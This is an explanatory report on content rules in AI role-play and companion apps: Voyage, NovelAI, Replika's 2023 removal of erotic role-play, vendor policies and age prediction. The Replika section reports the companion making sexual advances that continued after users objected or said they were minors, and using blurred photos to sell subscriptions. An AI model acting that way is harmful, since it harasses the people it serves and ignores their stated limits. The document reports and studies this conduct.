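Latitude wrote different rules for Voyage, the role-playing platform it launched in 2026. According to GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG*, players create every world themselves, and the worlds keep changing after they log off. A great many stories could therefore happen in a published world, so any single element is a poor guide to what players will find there.

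Latitude rates a Voyage world by its overall tone and themes. A cheerful fantasy world with one succubus in a distant castle could presumably stay at Teen, whereas AI Dungeon would rate it Mature. But the Voyage guidelines also contradict this by keeping a sentence from AI Dungeon's rules, under which any mention of higher-rated content automatically raises the rating. Latitude warns that the page is changing quickly, so the sentence may be a leftover.

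Voyage is stricter about sex than AI Dungeon and has no Unrated tier. Its Mature worlds may include strong romantic or suggestive tension, but explicit sexual content can't be published. AI Dungeon would accept Ada and Tom's consensual affair as Unrated, while a published Voyage world would have to leave out the explicit scenes. Private and unlisted worlds fall under the Walls Approach, as in AI Dungeon, so this limit too applies only to publishing.

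Latitude gives no reason for the stricter rule. Storychat, another story app, also bars explicit material and cites the policies of Apple, Google and Meta alongside its own. Latitude has offered AI Dungeon through app stores while keeping the Unrated tier, so store rules may have played a part but don't obviously explain the difference on their own. Latitude may want its new product to have a milder public image than AI Dungeon.

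### NovelAI's encrypted stories

NovelAI opened to the public on 16 June 2021, seven weeks after Latitude switched on its filter. According to AI Apps for Authors' *NovelAI*, the founders were writers and developers from AI Dungeon's community, and their company, Anlatan, is still a small remote team. On its fifth anniversary, NovelAI (2026) described its founding idea as letting people write "without limits and with privacy in mind".

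NovelAI keeps stories private by encrypting them in the player's browser, so its servers store only encrypted text. A flaw like the one AetherDevSecOps found in 2021 would expose only this encrypted text. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that people who reset a forgotten password lose every story stored on the servers, because the company can't recover them. This is good evidence that NovelAI doesn't hold the keys. AI Dungeon encrypts stories too, but Latitude decrypts them before sending them to the player's device, so it must be able to read them.

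Players can rely largely on encryption to protect their stored stories, but no story service of this kind has extended that protection to the scene in progress. The model can't process encrypted text, so each request sends an unencrypted portion of the story to NovelAI's machines. The company says it neither stores nor logs this text, and players have to take its word for that.

NovelAI promises "an unprecedented level of freedom" and describes no content rating or filter for private stories. Subscribers still accept terms of service, so the company isn't promising unlimited freedom. But a studio that can't read its users' stories has given up most of its ability to enforce content rules after the stories are written. Its main remaining options are to check text as the model generates it or to choose the model's training data.

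NovelAI's rules for shared work are much closer to Latitude's. Its public gallery, Explore, accepts only images so far, and staff review every post before it appears. NovelAI left several image-editing features out of Explore because they are harder to moderate and easier to misuse. It plans to add text later and will then have to decide which stories strangers may see, a problem Latitude addresses with its four ratings.

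### How a small studio gets its own model

NovelAI could refuse OpenAI's terms because other groups had released open-weight models. NovelAI's *Models* lists Sigurd among its first models, released in 2021. Sigurd was a version of GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. According to CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosts NovelAI, the studio fine-tuned it on novels and short stories. Sigurd was much smaller than the GPT-3 model behind AI Dungeon's Dragon, so players who switched gave up some quality for privacy.

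In 2023 NovelAI trained two models from scratch, Clio and then Kayra, so neither inherited another company's choices about what to refuse. Kayra had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens. A year later, NovelAI nevertheless returned to building on another company's model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B. The company explained in *Good Things Come in Threes* (2024) that this made more sense than continuing alone.

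The computing work in training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Meta had trained Llama's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times the work that went into Kayra, NovelAI's own best model. NovelAI planned to train Llama further on 400 to 500 billion tokens of its own text. By this estimate, that would take between 1.3 and 1.7 times the work that went into Kayra and produce a far stronger model. NovelAI released the resulting model, Erato, in September 2024.

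NovelAI's current model, Xialong, dates from 31 March 2026. It is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and has 355 billion parameters. NovelAI had earlier offered GLM-4.6 without fine-tuning, and warned that it might sometimes behave undesirably because Zhipu had trained it to follow instructions. NovelAI no longer needs a vendor's permission to run a model, but it has to train out any behavior it dislikes that comes from the vendor's training.

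### What it costs to run one

NovelAI charges $10, $15 or $25 a month and has no free version beyond a short trial. It doesn't publish what its text models cost to run, but their size allows a rough estimate. At one byte per parameter, its Xialong model needs 355 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, the chip in NovelAI's training cluster, has 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least five chips, and such servers usually hold eight. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server would cost about $11,700 a month, which is the fees of about 470 subscribers on the top plan. Kayra would fit on one chip, which the fees of about 58 such subscribers would cover. A busy service needs many copies, but a small company with a loyal audience can raise that kind of money. CoreWeave says NovelAI reached 40,000 users in its first three months.

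NovelAI's chief executive, Eren Doğan, said that moving to CoreWeave made responses three times as fast and cut cloud costs by 75%. CoreWeave published his remark in its marketing, and his figures are for the small GPT-J model, so the saving today could be quite different.

Because NovelAI charges flat fees, its profit on a subscriber falls the more they play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a median cost of $0.73 per million tokens across types of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models. Xialong can take in at least 28,672 tokens of story at a time. Someone who filled that space on each of 100 turns, every evening for a month, would use 86 million tokens, worth about $63 at the median price, while the top subscription costs $25. NovelAI's own costs are probably lower, since role-play tended to be cheap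 on OpenRouter and the studio runs its own servers, but the margin on such a player can't be large.

NovelAI has already faced this problem with image generation. Its newest image model costs more than twice as much to run as the previous one. The company said it had to choose between roughly doubling its top price and limiting use, and it limited use.

### Who can still stop NovelAI

NovelAI still depends on a payment company, Chargebee, to collect its subscriptions. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that in May 2025 the image-generation site Civitai, which also hosted its own service, lost card payments, so users could no longer start memberships or buy the site's currency by card. 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent, a more serious complaint than anyone has made about private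 prose. Still, the case shows that a site can lose most of its income within a week even if it keeps its models.

CoreWeave could also decline to host the service, and the law applies wherever NovelAI sells. NovelAI has mostly avoided the app stores. Players use it in a web browser or install it on a phone from the website, so Apple and Google don't review it, but people browsing the stores for games don't come across it either.

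NovelAI also depends on other companies to keep releasing large open-weight models, because the last model it trained from scratch dates from 2023. Nobody can take back its copy of GLM-4.6, but NovelAI would fall behind if those releases stopped.

### How much role-play runs on open-weight models

Many other customers have made the same choice as NovelAI. In the second half of 2025, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that went to open-weight models on OpenRouter. Programming, the next largest use, made up 15% to 20%. Open-weight models handled about a third of all OpenRouter traffic by then, so role-play on them was roughly a sixth of the total.

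In May 2025, closed models, which customers can reach only through a vendor, handled about 70% of role-play tokens. By late autumn, their share had fallen to 42%, while the share of open-weight models from outside China had risen from 22% to 43%. Chinese models made up the rest.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, never saw the text of any conversation. OpenRouter ran a Google classifier over about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned it to a topic. The researchers then grouped the topics into categories and counted everything Google labels "Adult" as role-play, whether or not it involved role-play.

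In a story game, the first 1,000 characters usually belong to the system prompt, so the method is quite good at identifying a role-playing app but poor at detecting what happens in it. About 15% of role-play tokens, across open and closed models, carried the "Adult" label, well below the 27% of fiction requests that Gupta and colleagues found to be explicit and the 31% of AI Dungeon adventures in the 2021 estimate. The 15% is probably too low, because a love story that becomes explicit in its fortieth turn still opens with the same innocent instructions, and people writing erotica may be less willing to share their data for a discount.

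Counting tokens also makes the number of people involved look larger than it is. A game that sends 4,000 tokens of context on each of 100 turns uses 400,000 tokens in an evening, though the player and the model may together have written only a few tens of thousands. Programming tools resend text in the same way, so comparing games with them is fairer than comparing games with, say, translation.

Aubakirova and colleagues think role-players favour open-weight models partly because these models have fewer content filters. That fits NovelAI's history, but the data can't separate the effect of filters from that of price. Role-play clustered among the cheaper uses on OpenRouter, and a studio that resends a long story every turn has a strong reason to pick a cheap model, whatever its stories contain. The data also don't show whether many players chose these models individually or one large app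 changed its supplier.

OpenRouter has no data on models that people run on their own computers, or on services like NovelAI that run their own copies, so more role-play must happen outside any vendor's policy than its figures show.

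## Replika and the removal of erotic role-play in 2023

In February 2023 the San Francisco company Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika without warning paying users. Users grieved because a character they had known for months or years now rejected them. Luka's filter mostly worked as intended, whereas Latitude's 2021 filter had angered players largely because of its mistakes.

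### What Luka sold

Luka launched Replika in 2017 as "the AI companion who cares". Users design and name an avatar, then talk to it for as long as they like. Basic conversation is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists subscription prices of $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or about $300 for life. Subscribers could choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and could engage it in erotic role-play. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

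Luka claimed 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers in July 2023, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). If all the subscribers paid the yearly price, they would bring in about $35 million a year.

Luka had used OpenAI's GPT-3 from June 2020, but by August 2021 it was running its own fine-tuned version of the older GPT-2, so OpenAI couldn't press Luka to change its content as it had pressed Latitude.

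### Advances that users did not want

The app also made sexual advances to people who hadn't asked for them. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, studied complaints about this in Replika's reviews on Google Play. The three researchers, from Drexel University, collected 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long ones and used software to pick out 35,105 negative reviews. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human readers rejected 240 of the flags, which left 800 reviews. A review could fall under more than one heading:

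| What the reviewer complained about | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or commands to stop that had no effect | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual talk very early in the acquaintance | 79 | 9.9% |
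| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, and the companion flirted anyway. In the seventh message, another reviewer's companion said it "missed" them and offered blurred lingerie pictures. Several reviewers said the app sent a blurred sexual photo and then offered a subscription to reveal it. If those accounts are right, some of the advances came from the way Luka sold the product, and Luka could have stopped them without restricting the role-play that subscribers started themselves.

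Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. One said that the sexual role-play continued after they had told the companion their age.

The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected. That isn't an estimate of the share of users who received unwanted advances, since most people never write a review and those who do are often annoyed. The count also misses some complaints. The researchers hand-checked the reviews GPT-3.5 had flagged, but they checked unflagged reviews only within a test sample of 500.

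Complaints rose after Luka let avatars send selfies in September 2022 and peaked that December, at 2.97% of the month's reviews, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, after its data end, but its timeline puts it in 2022.) Complaints fell considerably once Luka restricted sexual content, so the removal apparently helped the users who had never wanted that content.

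### The Italian order

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, urgently ordered Luka to limit its processing of personal data from users in Italy. The law firm Allen & Overy's *Italy* explains that the Garante was responding to press reports that Replika put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* reports that Luka said minors couldn't use Replika, but asked only for a name, an email address and a gender at sign-up.

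Luka had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done to comply. It risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

Under the order, Luka could no longer lawfully process data about people in Italy as it had before. Luka's response went much further, ending erotic role-play for adults everywhere.

### "Let's change the subject"

In the first days of February, companions that had readily joined in sexual scenes began to deflect them, often with "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters report, describes a user named Butterworth whose companion of three years, Lily Rose, began to rebuff him one day, although the two were "married" in the app.

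Luka published no notice or patch notes about the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Users had to work out for themselves whether it was a bug, a temporary filter or a new policy. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that confirmation came second-hand about a week later, when the administrator of a Facebook group said that Luka no longer allowed erotic chat. Some subscribers reported getting refunds.

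The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that users said the filter also interrupted relationship talk that wasn't erotic. But users complained most loudly about losing their companions. They called their Replikas "lobotomized", and the moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

One user, quoted in Know Your Meme's *Replika AI shuts down erotic role play, community shares suicide prevention resources*, described a mixture of grief and betrayal. The user had taken months to trust the companion enough to accept "the romance it kept pushing for", and then Luka took the romance away. The companion's persistence had produced an attachment in this case, though Google Play reviewers described the same behavior as harassment.

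### Luka's reason and other people's guesses

On 12 February, Luka's founder and chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and were necessary to keep Replika safe and secure for everyone. Her statement appears in a personal blog post, *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023). The Decoder reports that she also cited ethical concerns.

Research teams at Drexel and Harvard Business School both describe the removal as a response to the Italian order. The timing supports this, since users noticed the change within days of the order. But giovanh writes that Luka had begun filtering conversations as early as January. Luka also set the cut-off at 1 February, the day before the order, when it later restored the old version for existing customers. This evidence is weak, because the January account comes from one blogger and the first of a month is a natural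 date to choose. Still, Luka may already have been making the change when the order hurried or widened it.

PC Gamer considered two other motives: fear of liability for sexual content and sincere ethical conviction. Fear of liability would explain why Luka acted worldwide when only Italy had issued an order. A conviction that erotic role-play was unsafe is harder to reconcile with Luka's next actions.

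### The partial restoration

On 24 March, less than six weeks after calling the filters permanent, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version. She acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and said users felt their companion's personality was gone, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Kuyda wrote that the only remedy was to give people their partners back exactly as they had been.

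People who joined later did not get the option. The sign-up date is a reasonable proxy for attachment, since nobody who joined in March could have lost a companion in February, but it is a poor proxy for age. A 15-year-old who had signed up in January with a name and an email address qualified. The restored version's safety for children therefore depended entirely on the age checks that Luka had added after the Italian order.

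### What the Harvard study measured

De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues used the update to study what they call identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual.

Researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023, and compared posts from before and after 3 February. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of that rise came from people posting more, because the total number of posts quadrupled. The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%, and the rise lasted nearly a month.

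Sentiment on forums varies over time and by season, so the researchers made two comparisons. Averaged by day, the negative share rose by 11 percentage points around 3 February 2023. It fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022 and by 4 points around an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so something specific to February 2023 clearly upset these users.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I feel alone" and found 4 posts that mentioned mental-health problems before the change and 63 after it, a rise from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Even if a different person wrote each of the 63 posts, those people would be under 2% of the users in the sample. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects. Only 34 explicitly described such struggles, though 32 of those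 blamed changes to the companion.

De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data alone cannot establish causation. The Italian order, hostile press coverage and the hotline links all came in the same weeks, and any of them could have affected what people wrote. If giovanh is right about January, some users in the "before" group had already been affected, which would make the measured change too small.

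To test cause and effect, the team ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each person imagined an update after which the companion was either unchanged or cold and rejecting. Half also read that they could return to the old version. They then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
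| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return reduced mourning by about 12 points, but people whose companion had turned cold still mourned far more than those whose companion had not changed. The option slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Participants were predicting their reactions to an imaginary event, which involved general coldness rather than the loss of sex, and most regarded their companion as a friend.

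In a similar experiment with 302 users, the update improved the companion. Better language skills alone raised expected mourning from 14 to 21, and the score rose to 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with 600 other users at once. A studio could therefore upset players with an update it considers purely an upgrade.

In another survey, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. They expected to mourn Replika less than a pet but more than a favourite game character. Their expected disappointment was 75 for Replika and 70 for the game character, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing an ordinary game character may therefore cause less grief than losing Replika but about as much disappointment. However, the team recruited these users through the app's official forums, with help from Replika's chief executive, so they were probably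 among its keenest users.

### Later evidence on harm

The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, expanded to 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants (Ru, 2026, *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*). It now also covered OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika's change produced more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion completely (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). With both products, signs of poor mental health were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to. That fits the idea that the relationship matters more than the lost function, although distressed people may also be quicker to form such attachments.

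A broader study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result across 30 disruptions on several companion platforms. Language expressing anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased immediately. The increases in grief, stress and suicidal language were larger when a company removed or severely restricted the features that supported a relationship.

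The researchers measured what users wrote or expected to feel and did not diagnose anyone, so their results don't show how many people became ill. The 3,784 people who posted in early 2023 equal about 0.2% of the 2 million active users that Luka later claimed, and users who had stopped using the app or were relieved by the change had little reason to post. It is fair to conclude that the update distressed some attached users, but the number affected and how long their distress lasted beyond that month are unknown.

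### The fine of 2025

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated 10 April 2025, on grounds that concerned data rather than sex. It found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had published an inadequate privacy policy, and had no means of checking age either at registration or during use. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the breached provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law:

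- Article 5(1)(a) and (c), on lawful, fair and transparent processing and on collecting no more data than necessary
- Article 6, on having a legal basis
- Articles 12 and 13, on informing users
- Articles 24 and 25(1), on the company's responsibility for compliance and on building data protection into a product

The Garante also ordered Luka to make its data processing comply with the law and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

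The age checks that Luka had added still had several deficiencies more than two years after the order, according to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. Namvarpour and colleagues found that Luka was still promoting flirting, role-play and provocative selfies in Replika advertisements from the summer of 2024. Apple's 18+ rule now also applies to apps of this kind.

### Changing a character that someone loves

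Limits on violence usually change what can happen in a game, while limits on romance can change how a particular character treats the player. When AI Dungeon's filter blocked a story in 2021, the player saw "The AI doesn't know what to say", a message that plainly came from the software. Replika delivered its new limit in the companion's voice, so a change in company policy came across as rejection by a partner. A notice from Luka outside the conversation might have hurt less, though De Freitas and colleagues did not test that.

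The same problem would arise in a story game with a lasting love interest. If a studio forbids explicit scenes before release, players meet a reserved character and can decide whether they like the game. If it adds the rule after a year, the character they know starts refusing scenes it used to take part in. Only these later-restricted players lose something, even though both games now allow the same text.

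The case for acting at once was nevertheless strong. Luka had almost no means of keeping children out, some reviewers said they were children, and a regulator had just ordered the company to limit its use of Italian users' data. Giving subscribers a month's notice so they could say goodbye would have exposed minors, and adults who had objected, to another month of sexual advances, a risk they had not agreed to bear.

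That argument supports a quick restriction better than it supports the way Luka carried it out. Luka could have stopped unprompted advances and blurred-photo offers immediately, for everyone, without affecting couples like Butterworth and Lily Rose. It could also have suspended erotic role-play until a user passed an age check. This would still have hurt adults, and the Garante's later findings suggest that a sound check would have taken Luka a long time to build. But Luka could have announced the suspension the day it began, explaining the reason and how users could regain access, without delaying protection for children.

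Do and colleagues propose that companies assess a change's risks to users before making it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed a way for users' relationships with chatbots to end, even though new safety rules will probably end more of them.

Keeping the old version available is the remedy with the best evidence, but even in the experiment it removed only part of the expected mourning. It is easier for a company that runs its own models, as Luka did. A studio that uses a vendor's model can save a character's instructions and history, but it can't restore the model that produced the character's voice once the vendor withdraws it.

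## What model vendors allow in fiction, and OpenAI's shelved plan for erotica

A studio that rents its model must also follow the vendor's rules about sex and violence. Anthropic bans explicit scenes between adults. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention such scenes, but a studio still can't rely on OpenAI's models to write them. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults.

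### The written rules

OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. They forbid using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", for sexualising anyone under 18, or for exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent material. No clause bans romance or consensual sexual fiction about adults, but this doesn't guarantee that a studio can produce it, because OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably thinks this necessary to protect its service or anyone else.

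The section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* headed "Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content" prohibits depicting sex acts, writing about sexual fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats". It applies to both studios and their players. An earlier Anthropic policy banned pornography and "content meant for sexual gratification", including descriptions of sex. Under that wording, a studio could have argued that a love scene served the plot. The current wording leaves little room for that argument because it doesn't mention purpose.

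| Content of the story | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Romance between adults | No restriction | No restriction |
| Implied sex between adults | No restriction | Not mentioned, though the ban on "sexual fantasies" might cover some scenes |
| Explicit, consensual sex between adults | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Sexual violence | Banned as a use of the service, with nothing on whether fiction counts | No explicit scenes, and nothing that promotes, trivialises or glorifies it |
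| Graphic violence | Violence banned as a use of the service, again with nothing on fiction | Nothing that promotes, trivialises or glorifies it |
| Sexual content about minors | Banned, including role-play | Banned, including fiction and role-play |

The explicit affair between Ada and Tom, the clock repairers, could be published on AI Dungeon as Unrated. In a game that runs on Anthropic's models, their story can include courtship, a quarrel and a kiss, and probably a night together that the narrator skips. It can't describe the sex, even if every player is a verified adult.

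Anthropic is more lenient about violence. A story can describe a battlefield amputation in detail as long as it doesn't promote, trivialise or glorify the gore, though a comedy about beheadings might not be allowed. Anthropic's policy now also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), Anthropic exempted dark creative themes when it announced the rule, so the ban shouldn't affect a player who takes the part of a cruel jailer.

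OpenAI's wording on violence is harder to apply to fiction. OpenAI lists "terrorism or violence" among forbidden uses, which must mean real violence, because otherwise no game with a sword fight could use its models. By the same reasoning, the ban on sexual violence would cover only real acts, and a studio could include a rape in a serious story. OpenAI doesn't say whether it reads the clause that way, and a cautious studio would assume that the ban also covers fiction.

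The clause on minors could affect far more games. OpenAI prohibits "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" in developers' applications as well as in ChatGPT, according to its page on child exploitation. The ban on sexual roleplay is clear enough, but OpenAI doesn't define how much violence it has in mind. Read literally, the rule bars a 14-year-old from fighting goblins in a text adventure. A studio that sells fantasy games to teenagers would do well to ask OpenAI how it applies the rule before building on its models.

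The vendors' own chatbots follow somewhat different rules from those set for studios. Anthropic restricts its consumer apps to adults, but its *Child safety guidance for developers* lets studios serve minors if they add safeguards such as age verification and content filtering. ChatGPT accepts teenagers but doesn't allow them romantic role-play, a restriction that OpenAI's usage policies don't impose on studios. ChatGPT also has a filter against graphic erotica for users of all ages.

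### From the contract to the player

The contract makes the studio responsible for what its players type. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* states that developers are responsible for their users' compliance with the law. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released guidance for developers and a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Anthropic also monitors developers' traffic for violations.

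Most players never read the contract, so they usually discover the policy when the model refuses a request, as the vendor trained it to do. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should rank OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules are hard limits that nobody else can change, while others are defaults that apply until a developer or user asks for something different.

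A studio can therefore use its system prompt to make the narrator grim or foul-mouthed, switch the story to the first person, or rule out sex altogether. A player's request shouldn't override a ban on sex. No system prompt can permit sexual content involving minors.

The Model Spec of February 2025 classed erotica, like gore, as "sensitive" content that the model could write only in appropriate contexts, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI set this rule, and developers could not override it, so a system prompt asking for explicit love scenes would not have guaranteed them. The model would still have had to judge whether a romance game was an appropriate context, and it might not have judged the same way on every turn.

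The models also don't fully match the Spec. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that training can produce behavior that contradicts it. One user complained about such a gap in a thread on OpenAI's forum called *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.* The user had asked ChatGPT about the coming adult content, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again. That reply is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, since a model's answers about future releases are unreliable, but it does show how ChatGPT was responding to an adult customer at the time.

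A vendor may also filter a model's answers. Anthropic runs safeguards that can block an answer in real time, and it tells customers that a block does not by itself mean they have broken its policy. A vendor's filter will make mistakes about fiction, just as a studio's does, and a player can't tell whether the model, the vendor's filter or the studio's own filter stopped a scene. The studio can at least detect a blocked answer and show a plain notice instead, so that players don't mistake the block for a character's rejection, as Replika's users did.

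As a last resort, a vendor can restrict a studio's access to its models. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow its traffic, or limit, suspend or end its access. OpenAI's customers may appeal if they lose access. Even slower traffic could be a serious problem for a live game, since players wait for each turn.

OpenAI's November policy also makes it harder for a studio to prepare for losing access, because customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's. A studio with a million stories written by GPT-6 presumably can't fine-tune an open-weight replacement on them, even though those stories would be the best examples of its game's style. The same policy requires OpenAI's approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary story game should be exempt, because apps that only use a model to power their features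 don't need approval.

OpenAI can also grant individual partners exceptions to its usage policies. The only example it gives is national security work.

### How OpenAI promised erotica and then shelved it

In the first draft of its Model Spec, released in May 2024, OpenAI told models not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica and extreme gore. It added that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material for users of a suitable age, as Brown (2024) reported in Reason.

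In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults" while OpenAI faced scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users (Nolan, 2025). That month OpenAI (2025) also described a system it was building to predict whether a user was over or under 18. Users the system identified as minors would get a version with less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

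OpenAI planned to launch the adult mode in December 2025, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* also gives early 2026 as the launch date, citing Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. OpenAI delayed the launch again, and on 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

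The reported reasons for shelving the plan include technical problems as well as a need for research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers struggled to get models that had learned to avoid sex to write about it reliably. Models trained on data with sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which the engineers had trouble filtering out. Latitude had a similar problem with AI Dungeon, which was fine-tuned on stories containing material that Latitude's filter later had to block.

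OpenAI's advisers worried that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths. Some employees doubted that erotica had anything to do with the company's mission, and some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that investors had been alarmed when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of people who hadn't consented.

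Both outlets also report that OpenAI's age prediction was often wrong, with an error rate of about 10% according to The Next Web and above 10% according to Axios. This probably wasn't the only reason that mattered, because OpenAI could have asked everyone who wanted erotica for an identity document. Document checks would have put off some customers and raised privacy concerns, but they would have been closer to the "verified adults" of Altman's announcement. They would not have addressed the advisers' or investors' objections. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which is plausible, though the accounts of these arguments come from unnamed people.

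OpenAI's November 2026 policies do not mention an adult mode. The filter against graphic erotica was still in place when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models in August.

### A 10% error rate and a million players

Suppose a story game with 1,000,000 players offers explicit scenes to anyone its software classifies as an adult, and the software misclassifies 10% of minors and 10% of adults. The result depends on the share of players who are minors, so the table shows it for three invented shares.

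| Share of players under 18 | Minors who get explicit scenes | Adults who are locked out | Minors among those treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 95,000 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30,000 | 70,000 | 4.5% |

In every row, the software makes more mistakes about adults than about minors because there are more adults. Mistakes about adults are also easier for the studio to correct, since an adult who is locked out can complain and show a passport. A 15-year-old who gets in has no reason to complain, and an identity check that applies only to suspected minors would never reach that player.

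The studio could set the software to classify more users as minors. If this cut the error rate for minors to 2% but raised it for adults to 30% (again, invented figures), the game in the middle row would admit 2,000 minors and lock out 270,000 adults. Many of those adults would rather leave than upload a document.

The reports don't specify whether the 10% error rate is for minors, adults or all users. If a tenth of players are minors, a program that labelled every player an adult would be wrong about only 10% of them but would let in every minor. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a system protects children. A studio should ask its supplier what share of minors the system misses.

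A game might also estimate users' ages less accurately than ChatGPT does. OpenAI's system uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is active, what they talk about and what age they have given. What people talk about may be a weaker clue in a game, because players of all ages talk about dragons in a fantasy story, and a 40-year-old who sets a story in a school may be mistaken for a pupil.

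Still, a system that stops 90% of minors would be much better than Replika's sign-up form of early 2023. Whether 90% is enough depends on what the other 10% would see. Most studios could tolerate some minors seeing a sword fight, but few would tolerate them seeing explicit sex.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI used age prediction to restrict minors rather than to give adults more freedom. ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August 2026. It applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and to anyone the system predicts is under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The chatbot must not use romantic language with these users, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

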